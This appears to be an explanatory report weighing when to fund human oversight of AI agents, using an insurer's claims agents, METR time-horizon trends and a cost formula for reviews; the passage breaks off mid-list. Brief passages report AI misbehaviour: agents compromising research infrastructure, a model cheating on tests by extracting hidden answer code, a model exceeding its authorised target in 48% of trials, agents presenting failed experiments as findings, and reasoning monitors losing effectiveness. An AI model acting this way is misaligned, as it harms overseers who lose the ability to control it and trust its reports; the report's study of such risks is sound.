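# When to invest in human oversight of AI while models keep improving

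## What is an organisation deciding when it invests in human oversight now or later?

Human oversight of AI is the work of people who check, steer, approve, stop or audit an AI system and can act on what they find. An organisation does this work through an oversight function, which consists of staff and their skills, tools, records, procedures and authority. Developers (the organisations that build AI models) and deployers (the organisations that use them) both pay for oversight functions while the models keep changing.

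An insurer might use AI agents to handle part of its motor claims. An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to plan and carry out a goal stated in plain words. The insurer's agents read the claim file, check the policy and propose a payment. The insurer could spend next year's budget on ten reviewers, who would take about six months to recruit and train. Its head of operations would rather wait. She argues that next year's model will make fewer mistakes, and that the team may spend half a year learning to catch errors that no longer occur. A software firm whose agents write code faces the same choice about code reviewers. Both firms may agree that oversight is worth having but not know which parts of it to buy before they see the next model, or how much of the money they would lose by guessing wrong.

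### What human oversight consists of

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe oversight as supervision that allows people to recognise an agent's failures and deal with them. A user states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and connected software executes the plan. Something can go wrong at each step. On their account, effective oversight has four components:

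- **Knowledge:** a realistic picture of what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- **Observation:** the ability to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools as well as its final output.
- **Control:** the means to limit the agent's tools and data, to require confirmation before certain actions and to forbid others.
- **Intervention:** pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

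Intervention depends on the other three. A stop button is little help to a claims reviewer who cannot tell that the agent has misread the policy. Passi and Singh found that people who build agents still tend to add intervention first, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

People use these components at different times. Before the agent runs, they steer it. For example, the insurer might cap the payments an agent can propose and block its access to some files. While it runs, they monitor it, perhaps with a compulsory pause before any large payment. Afterwards they audit it, reviewing closed claims and the agent's records to see how it reached each figure.

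Auditing can easily stop at the output and miss errors in the steps that produced it. During Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a small light on and off. The agent's numbers fell within the permitted tolerance. The team discovered only by going through the steps that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, whose average happened to be close. An insurer's agent could similarly settle a claim for roughly the right sum by applying the wrong clause. But reading the steps is laborious. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

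### What the money buys

Passi and Singh want deployers to set aside time, training and staff for oversight, to adopt a system only if they get access to its logs, and to name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order a rerun. Their list should also include independently checked reference data, such as a few hundred past claims on which experienced adjusters agreed without seeing the agent's answer. Without such data, the insurer cannot tell how often its agents or reviewers are wrong.

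Most of these purchases have a sunk cost, which the organisation cannot recover, and a recurring cost, which it can stop paying.

| Purchase | Sunk part | Recurring part |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Recruitment | Pay, and hours kept free of other duties |
| Training | First course and supervised practice | Refreshers when the model or the task changes |
| Review tools | Building them or fitting them to existing systems | Licences, computing, maintenance |
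| Logs and access limits | Design of records and permissions | Storage, and revision as agents gain new tools |
| Independently checked reference data | Expert time to settle the right answers | Replacement of stale or overly easy cases |
| Authority to stop a system | Drafting and agreeing the rules | Delay and lost output whenever someone uses it |

Pay may well be the largest item over several years, but the insurer can end it with notice, whereas it cannot get back the months of training. This matters for timing because an organisation can gain by postponing a sunk cost until it knows more. That gain, called the option value of waiting, comes from the items in the middle column.

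### Capability, reliability and the time horizon

The head of operations expects a better model, which could mean a more capable one or a more reliable one. Capability is how hard a task a model can do when it works as intended, and reliability is how often it works as intended. The biologists in Passi and Singh's study had to distinguish the two. One successful run showed that an agent could sometimes complete a task, but they needed repeated successes under the same conditions to know whether anyone could depend on it.

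In a November 2026 result from a test of analysis on real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts and failed at least once on the rest. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports these figures, which come from the company. If every question were equally hard, a success rate of about 91% per attempt would produce that result, since 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.625.

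Some questions are harder than others, and failures cluster on particular ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. The pattern of failures matters to an insurer because reviewers can learn to pull out the kinds of claim on which an agent always fails, but they will find scattered failures only by sampling widely or checking everything.

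*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the best-known measure of capability, METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's probability of success as a function of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent runs.

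METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. An insurer would probably want the 99% figure most.

### How fast the horizon grows, and who disputes it

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are about four months, which is also the pace of the earlier chart in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

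The horizons themselves are much less certain than their growth. On 8 May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In January its set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. METR (2026) also calculated in March that other reasonable choices of curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

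On 20 November METR published an update using longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Within days, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

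Critics doubt that we can learn much about work from this measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the contrived tasks and the small, biased sample of human testers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% bar "does not address reliable performance". Naam's objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is the most useful for a deployer because he compares the benchmark with records of real work. He estimates that the 80% success horizon for tasks inside AI companies is about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

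OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. It reports that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at a modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. The slow growth Naam describes is at an 80% success rate. Together, these findings suggest that capability has risen faster than reliability, though OpenAI's data cover only one company and the mix of tasks may have shifted.

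### What the pace means for a hiring plan

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *m* months by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/*d*. With a four-month doubling time and six months to hire and train, the factor is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. When the insurer's reviewers start work, the models' horizons would be about 2.8 times as long as the ones it planned the team for.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
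|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, since 2019 | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 4 months | Earlier chart, in Newsroom America | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update, in Faisal | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 4.1 times | 17 times |

Even in the slowest row, the horizon nearly doubles before the first reviewer is ready. Forecasts have also become outdated quickly. Early in 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that predictions only a month old already felt "much too conservative". Progress may also speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure comes from METR's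 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The insurer cannot tell from any of this how long a claim its agents can handle, because horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put horizons at similar levels for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which the AI has to operate a computer by sight. An agent that clicks through old claims software may be closer to that lower level. METR did find similar exponential trends in other fields, so a planner can use the growth factor from the chart, with some caution, but has to measure the starting level on the firm's own claims, which requires reference data.

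A longer horizon also does not shrink the error rate by the same factor. It may lead managers to give the agents longer jobs, so that each reviewer has more steps to follow per claim. The insurer could spare the team this change by keeping its old model, but only for a time, because developers withdraw models. In January, METR could not remeasure some earlier models because they were no longer publicly available.

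### Two questions behind the worry about obsolescence

People feared that oversight would go out of date before these figures appeared. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* ends by suggesting that the promise of keeping people involved could prove "just a placeholder". The head of operations has the same fear about her ten reviewers. Her fear raises two questions, and the insurer could answer each differently.

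One question is whether the organisation will need less checking as models improve. That depends on how often the agents fail at their work, how serious each failure is and how many tasks they are given. If the error rate halves while the number of tasks triples, reviewers face 50% more errors. The need for checking also depends on the kind of work. In METR's November tests, models were asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task with no automatic check on success, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

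The other question is whether today's methods of checking will still catch the errors that remain. Suppose the agents' error rate falls from one claim in 20 to one in 200, and the remaining errors occur deep in long chains of reasoning about liability. The insurer would need less checking, but reviewers trained to spot misread dates and wrong policy numbers might miss most of these errors. Passi and Singh expect a similar problem, because better agents fail less often and people watching a system that is nearly always right become complacent. A new model might instead make the same mistakes on five times as many claims. The existing training and tools would still work, but the insurer would have too few reviewers.

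The head of operations has so far argued only that the next model will make fewer mistakes. If she is right, that is a reason to hire fewer than ten reviewers, but she still has to decide what to train them to look for.

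## Will better models need less human checking?

The head of operations expects next year's agents to make fewer mistakes. If they do, each check will catch fewer. Whether a check is still worthwhile also depends on how much a missed mistake costs, what share of mistakes reviewers catch and how long they take. A short formula combines these quantities to give the value of reviewing one output.

### What one review is worth

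Suppose an agent proposes a payment, and the insurer can either pay it at once or ask a reviewer to check it first. The proposal is defective with probability *p*. The reviewer catches a defect with probability *d*, the detection rate, and each catch averts a loss *L*, so a review averts *p·d·L* on average. It costs *c* whatever the reviewer finds. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. With probability 1 − *p* the proposal is sound, and they wrongly reject a fraction *f* of sound proposals, at a cost of *K* each in rework and delay. The net value of one review is therefore

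*V* = *p·d·L* − *c* − (1 − *p*)·*f·K*

In this hypothetical example, 5% of proposals are defective, and reviewers catch 70% of them. A missed defect costs $2,000, a review costs $20, and reviewers reject 2% of sound proposals at $100 each. Then *V* is 70 − 20 − 1.90, or about $48. If the next model cuts the defect rate to 0.5%, *V* becomes 7 − 20 − 1.99, or about −$15, and the insurer should stop reviewing. If the insurer then gives the better agents claims on which a missed defect costs $20,000, *V* returns to about $48.

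Setting *V* to zero gives the defect rate at which a review just pays for itself:

*p* = (*c* + *f·K*) / (*d·L* + *f·K*)

The break-even rate is about 1.6% with the starting numbers and about 0.16% with $20,000 at stake. The table adds two cases in which the review changes but the agent doesn't improve. *K* and *f* stay the same throughout.

| Case | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | *V* | Expected loss with no review |
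|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agent | 5% | 0.7 | $2,000 | $20 | $48 | $100 |
| Better agent, same claims | 0.5% | 0.7 | $2,000 | $20 | −$15 | $10 |
| Better agent, larger claims | 0.5% | 0.7 | $20,000 | $20 | $48 | $100 |
| Claims that take five times as long to check | 5% | 0.7 | $2,000 | $100 | −$32 | $100 |
| Reviewer who misses most defects | 5% | 0.2 | $2,000 | $20 | −$2 | $100 |

A negative *V* can mean that the agent has become reliable, as in the second row, where the insurer loses only $10 per unchecked claim. It can also mean that finding the agent's mistakes costs too much. On the slow claims in the fourth row, the insurer saves money by not reviewing but still loses $100 a claim.

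When defects are rarer, each rejection is also less likely to be correct. Among 1,000 claims with a 5% defect rate, reviewers catch 35 defects and reject 19 sound claims. With a 0.5% defect rate, they catch three or four defects and reject about 20 sound claims.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a closely related model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker who spots an error has to redo the task, which takes time and may fail, so catching an error saves less than the full loss it would cause. The model omits false rejections but lets workers choose how hard to check, with each increase in effort finding fewer additional errors.

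In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker decides how much to check but values the outcome differently from the employer. In the starting example, a reviewer who bears all the effort of a check but feels only a quarter of the loss would skip it, because $20 of effort outweighs a $17.50 benefit, even though the insurer would gain $48. Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in skill can move a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task unchecked, and that a better AI can lead some workers to check less than their employer needs. The model assumes fully rational workers, so complacency would reduce checking further. The result is theoretical, but it gives managers a reason not to let each reviewer decide how much to check.

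### What else changes when the model improves

A better model lowers *p* on the same job, but organisations tend to give better models different jobs. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks to agents.

Longer tasks can cancel out a gain in reliability. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, and no later step repairs the damage, a 50-step task ends in a defect about 4.9% of the time. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step has about the same defect rate on 500-step tasks. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, which lowers the rate. But a reviewer who has to follow every step of the longer task has ten times as much to read, so *c* rises even if *p* does not.

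The number of outputs also grows. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Even researchers who did nothing but supervise would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. *V* concerns one output, so it doesn't account for volume, but volume limits what an organisation can review. Once the insurer has more claims than its reviewers can check properly, checking one means leaving another unchecked and losing the value of that review, so the insurer should review the claims with the highest *V* first.

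Wider permissions raise *L*. If an agent can send a payment rather than only propose it, people may not have time to correct a mistake. The loss can also spread beyond the task. In July, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Finally, *d* may fall, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

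### Can checking keep up with automation?

The slow claims in the table, where mistakes remain common but checking costs too much, are the subject of a broader economic argument. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work falls much faster than the cost of verifying it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) They write the cost of automating a task as

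*c*<sub>A</sub> = *H* / (*K*<sub>C</sub> × (*A* + *K*<sub>IP</sub>))

*H* measures how complex the task is, in the sense of how many hard-to-measure variables the right answer depends on. *K*<sub>C</sub> is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *K*<sub>IP</sub> is proprietary knowledge, such as an insurer's claim records. They write the cost of verifying the result as

*c*<sub>H</sub> = *w* × *t* / *S*

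Here *w* is the verifier's wage, *S* is the verifier's experience and *t* is the time until the outcome is known. A compiler reveals a coding error in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to show. Catalini and colleagues count this delay as a cost because someone is liable for the error until it is found. Experience helps a verifier foresee the outcome, but experienced people charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, expert checking becomes more expensive.

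Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task (*c*<sub>A</sub>) and leaves the cost of verifying (*c*<sub>H</sub>) unchanged. A firm automates a task once *c*<sub>A</sub> falls below the human wage, but it can afford to verify the result only if *c*<sub>H</sub> is below a budget *B*. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen, and firms to profit from deploying agents that nobody checks.

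Much of this conclusion follows from how they set up the equations. Computing power appears in one cost and not in the other. They also define human verification as the part of checking that nobody can yet reduce to a measurement. Once someone turns a check into an automatic test, it counts as execution in the model, even though the test saves the deployer hours of work.

Catalini and colleagues claim that biology limits human verification, which is true of a person working unaided. Nobody can read 500 steps in a minute, and total human working time is finite, though a single insurer can hire more adjusters if it pays enough. But how long a check takes depends heavily on tools. A log that shows which policy clause the agent applied, alongside the clause's text, might cut a 20-minute check to five minutes. Catalini and colleagues themselves propose tools that condense agents' behaviour into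 signals experts can use, and simulated practice to build experience faster. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further, arguing that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit human performance on most tasks. On that view *c*<sub>H</sub> can fall a long way, though nobody has shown that it falls as fast as the cost of computing.

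AI-assisted review, in which one AI system examines another's work and a person decides, might lower the cost further. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots and so create false confidence. An organisation can test for shared blind spots using cases with known answers.

An organisation can also find out about errors sooner. A customer whom the insurer underpays will probably complain within days, but one whom it overpays may never mention it. Fresh reference data could reveal those overpayments within a week or two.

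Experience is harder to replace. In the model, people gain it partly by doing the work, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future verifiers. This is plausible, but the effect would take years to appear, and it matters more to a profession as a whole than to an employer planning next year's hiring.

For a deployer, the most doubtful assumption is that unverified work contributes nothing to output. The verification budget *B* also doesn't depend on how often agents fail. In the formula for *V*, by contrast, the most that an insurer should pay for a check is *p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·K*, which shrinks as the agent improves. Suppose an agent settled small claims wrongly once in 10,000 cases, and checking them cost more than *B*. Catalini and colleagues would still count those claims as part of the gap, although the insurer would lose almost nothing. The gap therefore measures the amount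 of unchecked work, which can grow while the resulting losses shrink.

The argument is strongest for long tasks where agents still fail fairly often and people find out late whether the work was right. Cheaper computing alone will not make those tasks cheaper to check, and the insurer's largest liability disputes are probably among them.

### How much people still contribute

Some of the most direct evidence on how often agents still need people comes from AI research, where agents are heavily used. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Over the six months before September 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks "involved 1 or more interventions" by a person.

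The wording does not establish that more than half would have failed without help, because a researcher may step in to change the goal or save time as well as to correct an error. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these may well be the ones that most need human judgement. However, it concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. Much of this steering happens while the agent is running, so an organisation that budgets only for reviewing finished outputs would not account for it.

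METR's 11-week study of Anthropic points to the same conclusion. According to The Indian Express, the study found that human researchers remained in control and used models largely as research assistants, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents do research with little human involvement. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect changes in the data given to a model for tables. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original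 papers then graded the agent-written papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

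Both papers still failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, abandoned them after small, weak tests, and presented the failures as findings. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget left.

The study also offers some evidence on AI reviewers. The agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the flaws that the human graders later named. But it mixed serious flaws with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. The study therefore provides some evidence about the formula's *d* for AI reviewers, but none about *f*.

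Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When one question was rerun with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the failures recurred. Newer agents might do better, since Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

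These results suggest that an organisation should use a separate *p* for each kind of task an agent does. The insurer's agents may be nearly faultless at extracting dates and adding up repair bills, yet unreliable at deciding whether a claimant's account is believable. If the insurer used an average across both, it would check too much arithmetic and too few decisions about credibility.

### How far reliability has to improve

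METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how long a fall in *p* might take. *tdko's shortform* relays METR's 2025 figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Even on 25-minute tasks, then, it failed one time in five, far above the 1.6% at which the insurer's reviews are no longer worth their cost.

If METR's fitted curve keeps its shape as models improve and the horizon doubles every four months, the failure rate on a 25-minute task would fall from 20% with GPT-5 to 5% after about 11 months and 1.6% after about 20 months. These estimates are rough because METR doesn't publish horizons for success rates above 80%. Naam found that the 80% horizon on real work has grown slowly, so the improvement could take longer.

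The calculation also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI barely changed between tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes, but rose with task length outside that range. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If difficulty follows the same pattern for claims as for METR's software tasks, an agent that can handle two-minute claims may soon handle half-hour ones, while disputes that take an adjuster all day could need human review for much longer.

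But task length is an unreliable way to choose which claims to check. A commenter in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a LessWrong discussion, notes that Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks and about half of its four-to-16-hour tasks. Reviewers who checked only the longest tasks would have missed many failures.

Narayanan's team measured reliability more broadly, using models that three leading companies had released over about two years. It tested the models' consistency, their robustness to small changes, how well they recognized their own failures, and how much harm those failures did. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, which is a reason not to infer a lower *p* from a higher benchmark score. Narayanan forecasts from these measurements that human effort will shift from building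 systems to evaluating them.

### Where review stops paying for itself

The head of operations is probably right already about some work, such as windscreen claims, where the insurer pays an approved repairer a fixed price. Each mistake costs little, the insurer can recover an overpayment from the next invoice, and software can compare the bill with the price list. If 5% of claims are defective and that comparison catches 90% of the defects, about 0.5% of the claims that reach a reviewer are defective. *V* is then about −$15, the same as if the insurer had bought a model that made a tenth as many mistakes. Reviewers may also find the remaining defects the hardest to see, which would further weaken the case for a human check.

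Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours. This was technical support rather than oversight, but it has the features that favour automation, because the researcher finds out quickly and clearly whether the experiment runs again.

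Adding a person can also do harm. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated tasks done by people alone, by machines alone and by both together. On complex tasks, the combination could be the most valuable option, but only when people and machines improved on each other's work. Otherwise it could do worse than either alone, because the benefit was too small to justify the extra cost. Similarly, the reviewer in the table who catches only 20% of defects loses the insurer about $2 a claim, even though the agent errs one time in 20. Zanardelli also found that when surprises are common, a good combination is still needed even if machines become cheaper and better. These simulated results depend on the costs and skills he assumed.

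An insurer that stops reviewing every windscreen claim still needs to know that *p* is low, and *V* doesn't include the value of reviewing claims to measure *p*. If the break-even rate is 1.6%, a careful independent check of about 190 randomly chosen claims would have to find no defects before the insurer could be 95% confident that its agents' defect rate was below 1.6%. It would need a new sample whenever it changed the model or gave the agents a different kind of claim.

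## Which parts of an oversight function go out of date, and which last?

The right answers to the insurer's reference claims will stay the same when the next model arrives, but what its reviewers have learned about the old model's mistakes may be useless. Most of an oversight function lies between these extremes. The parts that depend on how much a model produces or how it tends to fail go out of date with the model, while those that depend on the insurer's own business last longer but also need upkeep.

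### Reading every line

Reviewers who read everything can keep up only while output grows no faster than they can read. Software teams reached that limit early. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. The projects added 281% more code in the first month, but the increase wore off after two months. Reviewers working at the same speed for the same hours could have read only about a quarter of the first month's code. The paper also cites records from more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each proposed change.

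Hiring adds hours of review, but it doesn't help when reviewers can't judge the outputs they read. An insurance adjuster can check a windscreen bill line by line, but a long argument about who caused a five-car collision may look sound on every page and still be wrong. The procedure of reading everything then goes out of date, but the adjuster's knowledge of claims remains useful for sampling and for hard cases.

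### Tests that models outgrow

A test suite saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Suppose the insurer tests an agent on 200 reference claims. An agent that errs on one claim in 200 will get them all right about 37% of the time, and an agent that errs on one in 1,000 will do so about 82% of the time. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence about which agent the insurer has, even though one makes five times as many mistakes as the other.

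Well-known public tests have worn out quickly:

| Test | Introduced | Sign of wear | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI says it no longer measures coding ability well, February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | OpenAI reports a score of 98%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| METR's suite 1.0 | March 2025 | METR replaces it, January 2026 | 10 months |
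| METR's suite 1.1 | January 2026 | METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable, May 2026 | 4 months |

SWE-bench Verified pairs real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also reports that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The tests also accept bad fixes. Shen and colleagues found that a stricter suite, SWE-ABS, rejects 18.6% of 14,446 passing fixes from 39 agents. The stricter tests sometimes require more than the bug report did, so the true share of defective fixes is probably lower, but a firm that skipped review whenever a fix passed would have accepted many of them.

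FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, went out of date because models learned to solve it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% and describes the test as saturated.

METR tried to keep its test suite hard enough for new models by adding longer tasks. Suite 1.1 raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already called the suite "nearly saturated". A handful of tasks can decide the result when a model is near the limit of a suite. When METR left out tasks whose solutions were public, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes.

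Models can also pass a test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) reported that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The insurer's private claims are less likely to leak into training data, but they will become too easy, as these public tests did. Judging by those tests, the insurer should probably expect to replace part of its set every year.

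### Methods fitted to one model

Some developers and deployers read a model's written reasoning to see how it reached an answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring is less informative for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a similar statement about the November model. An organisation that relies on written reasoning therefore needs a second source of evidence, such as a record of the agent's actions.

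Review procedures may not transfer between models either. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) reports that requiring models to review their own drafts helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps because Opus had already caught most of what a second reading could find. Shen and colleagues found that their largest reviewing model did about as well at medium effort as at high effort, within a preset margin, but could not show the same for two smaller models. An insurer that tuned the effort setting for one reviewing model would have to test it again for the next.

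A monitoring tool can also become less effective when only the agent changes. METR had one model watch another for signs that it was pursuing a hidden extra task, and the monitor's accuracy depended on how capable the two models were relative to each other. If the insurer upgrades its claims agent and keeps last year's monitor, the monitor's old detection rate no longer applies.

### Parts that last longer

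A log of which files an agent opened, which clause it applied and what it proposed to pay is useful whichever model did the work, although the method of reading it may go out of date. The insurer has to add fields when agents gain new tools, but reading the log is the larger problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) searched 1,601 records of agents' work for cheating. Each record was too long for a model to read at once, so they used an AI monitor that worked through the records in pieces.

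**Access limits.** As long as the limit holds, an agent without permission to send money cannot send it, however capable it is. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A deployer that relied on the model to stay within its target would have been much less protected with Sol than with Astra, whereas an enforced limit applies to both. But enforcement becomes less reliable as models get better at finding weaknesses, and OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and similar models. The insurer can keep the rule that agents may not send payments, but it should retest the enforcement with every new model.

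**Stop authority.** A rule that the duty manager may halt all payments doesn't depend on any model, but it becomes less effective if agents act faster than she can. If she takes 20 minutes to notice a fault, it affects 200 customers at 600 payments an hour and 2,000 at 6,000 an hour. The insurer may have to add an automatic pause, but it still needs someone with the authority to decide when payments restart. This argument, like most of the case for incident procedures, is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

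Incident procedures last when they cover tasks that someone has to do whatever caused the fault, such as contacting customers, recovering money, preserving records and telling the regulator. Steps that assume a particular system are more likely to go out of date. For example, an instruction to go back to the previous model is useless if the developer has withdrawn that model.

**Independently checked reference data** stays useful when the model changes, because the right answer to a past claim stays the same. But people sometimes get that answer wrong. Chen and colleagues relied on existing benchmarks, whose labels can contain such errors. Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels on the 90 code changes in their study and altered 11, eight from "wrong" to "correct" and three from "correct" to "wrong". The insurer should expect some errors in its own answers, and must also retire claims when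 policy wording or repair prices change.

People need **domain knowledge** to decide what counts as an error. In their final labelling, Shen and colleagues marked 55 changes as wrong, but for 32 of these the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. When they left those cases out, their main findings about accuracy no longer held. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same difficulty for an AI reviewer without an outside specification, which can check code only against itself, not against what its users wanted.

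Domain knowledge can become less valuable as it becomes less scarce. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their experience into the data that trains their replacements. An insurer's experts may also lose their skill if they stop handling claims. But when the insurer launches a new policy or faces a new court ruling, it needs someone to work out the right answers, which old records may not contain.

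### How AI-assisted review works

The insurer could run AI-assisted review in four steps:

1. It gives the reviewing model the claim file, the policy and the proposed payment, but not the first agent's explanation, so that the reviewer has to reach its own view.
2. The reviewer checks the payment against the documents, repeats any calculations, and returns a verdict with its reasons and the passages it relied on.
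3. A person reads the claims that the reviewer rejected and a random sample of those it accepted, and decides what to pay.
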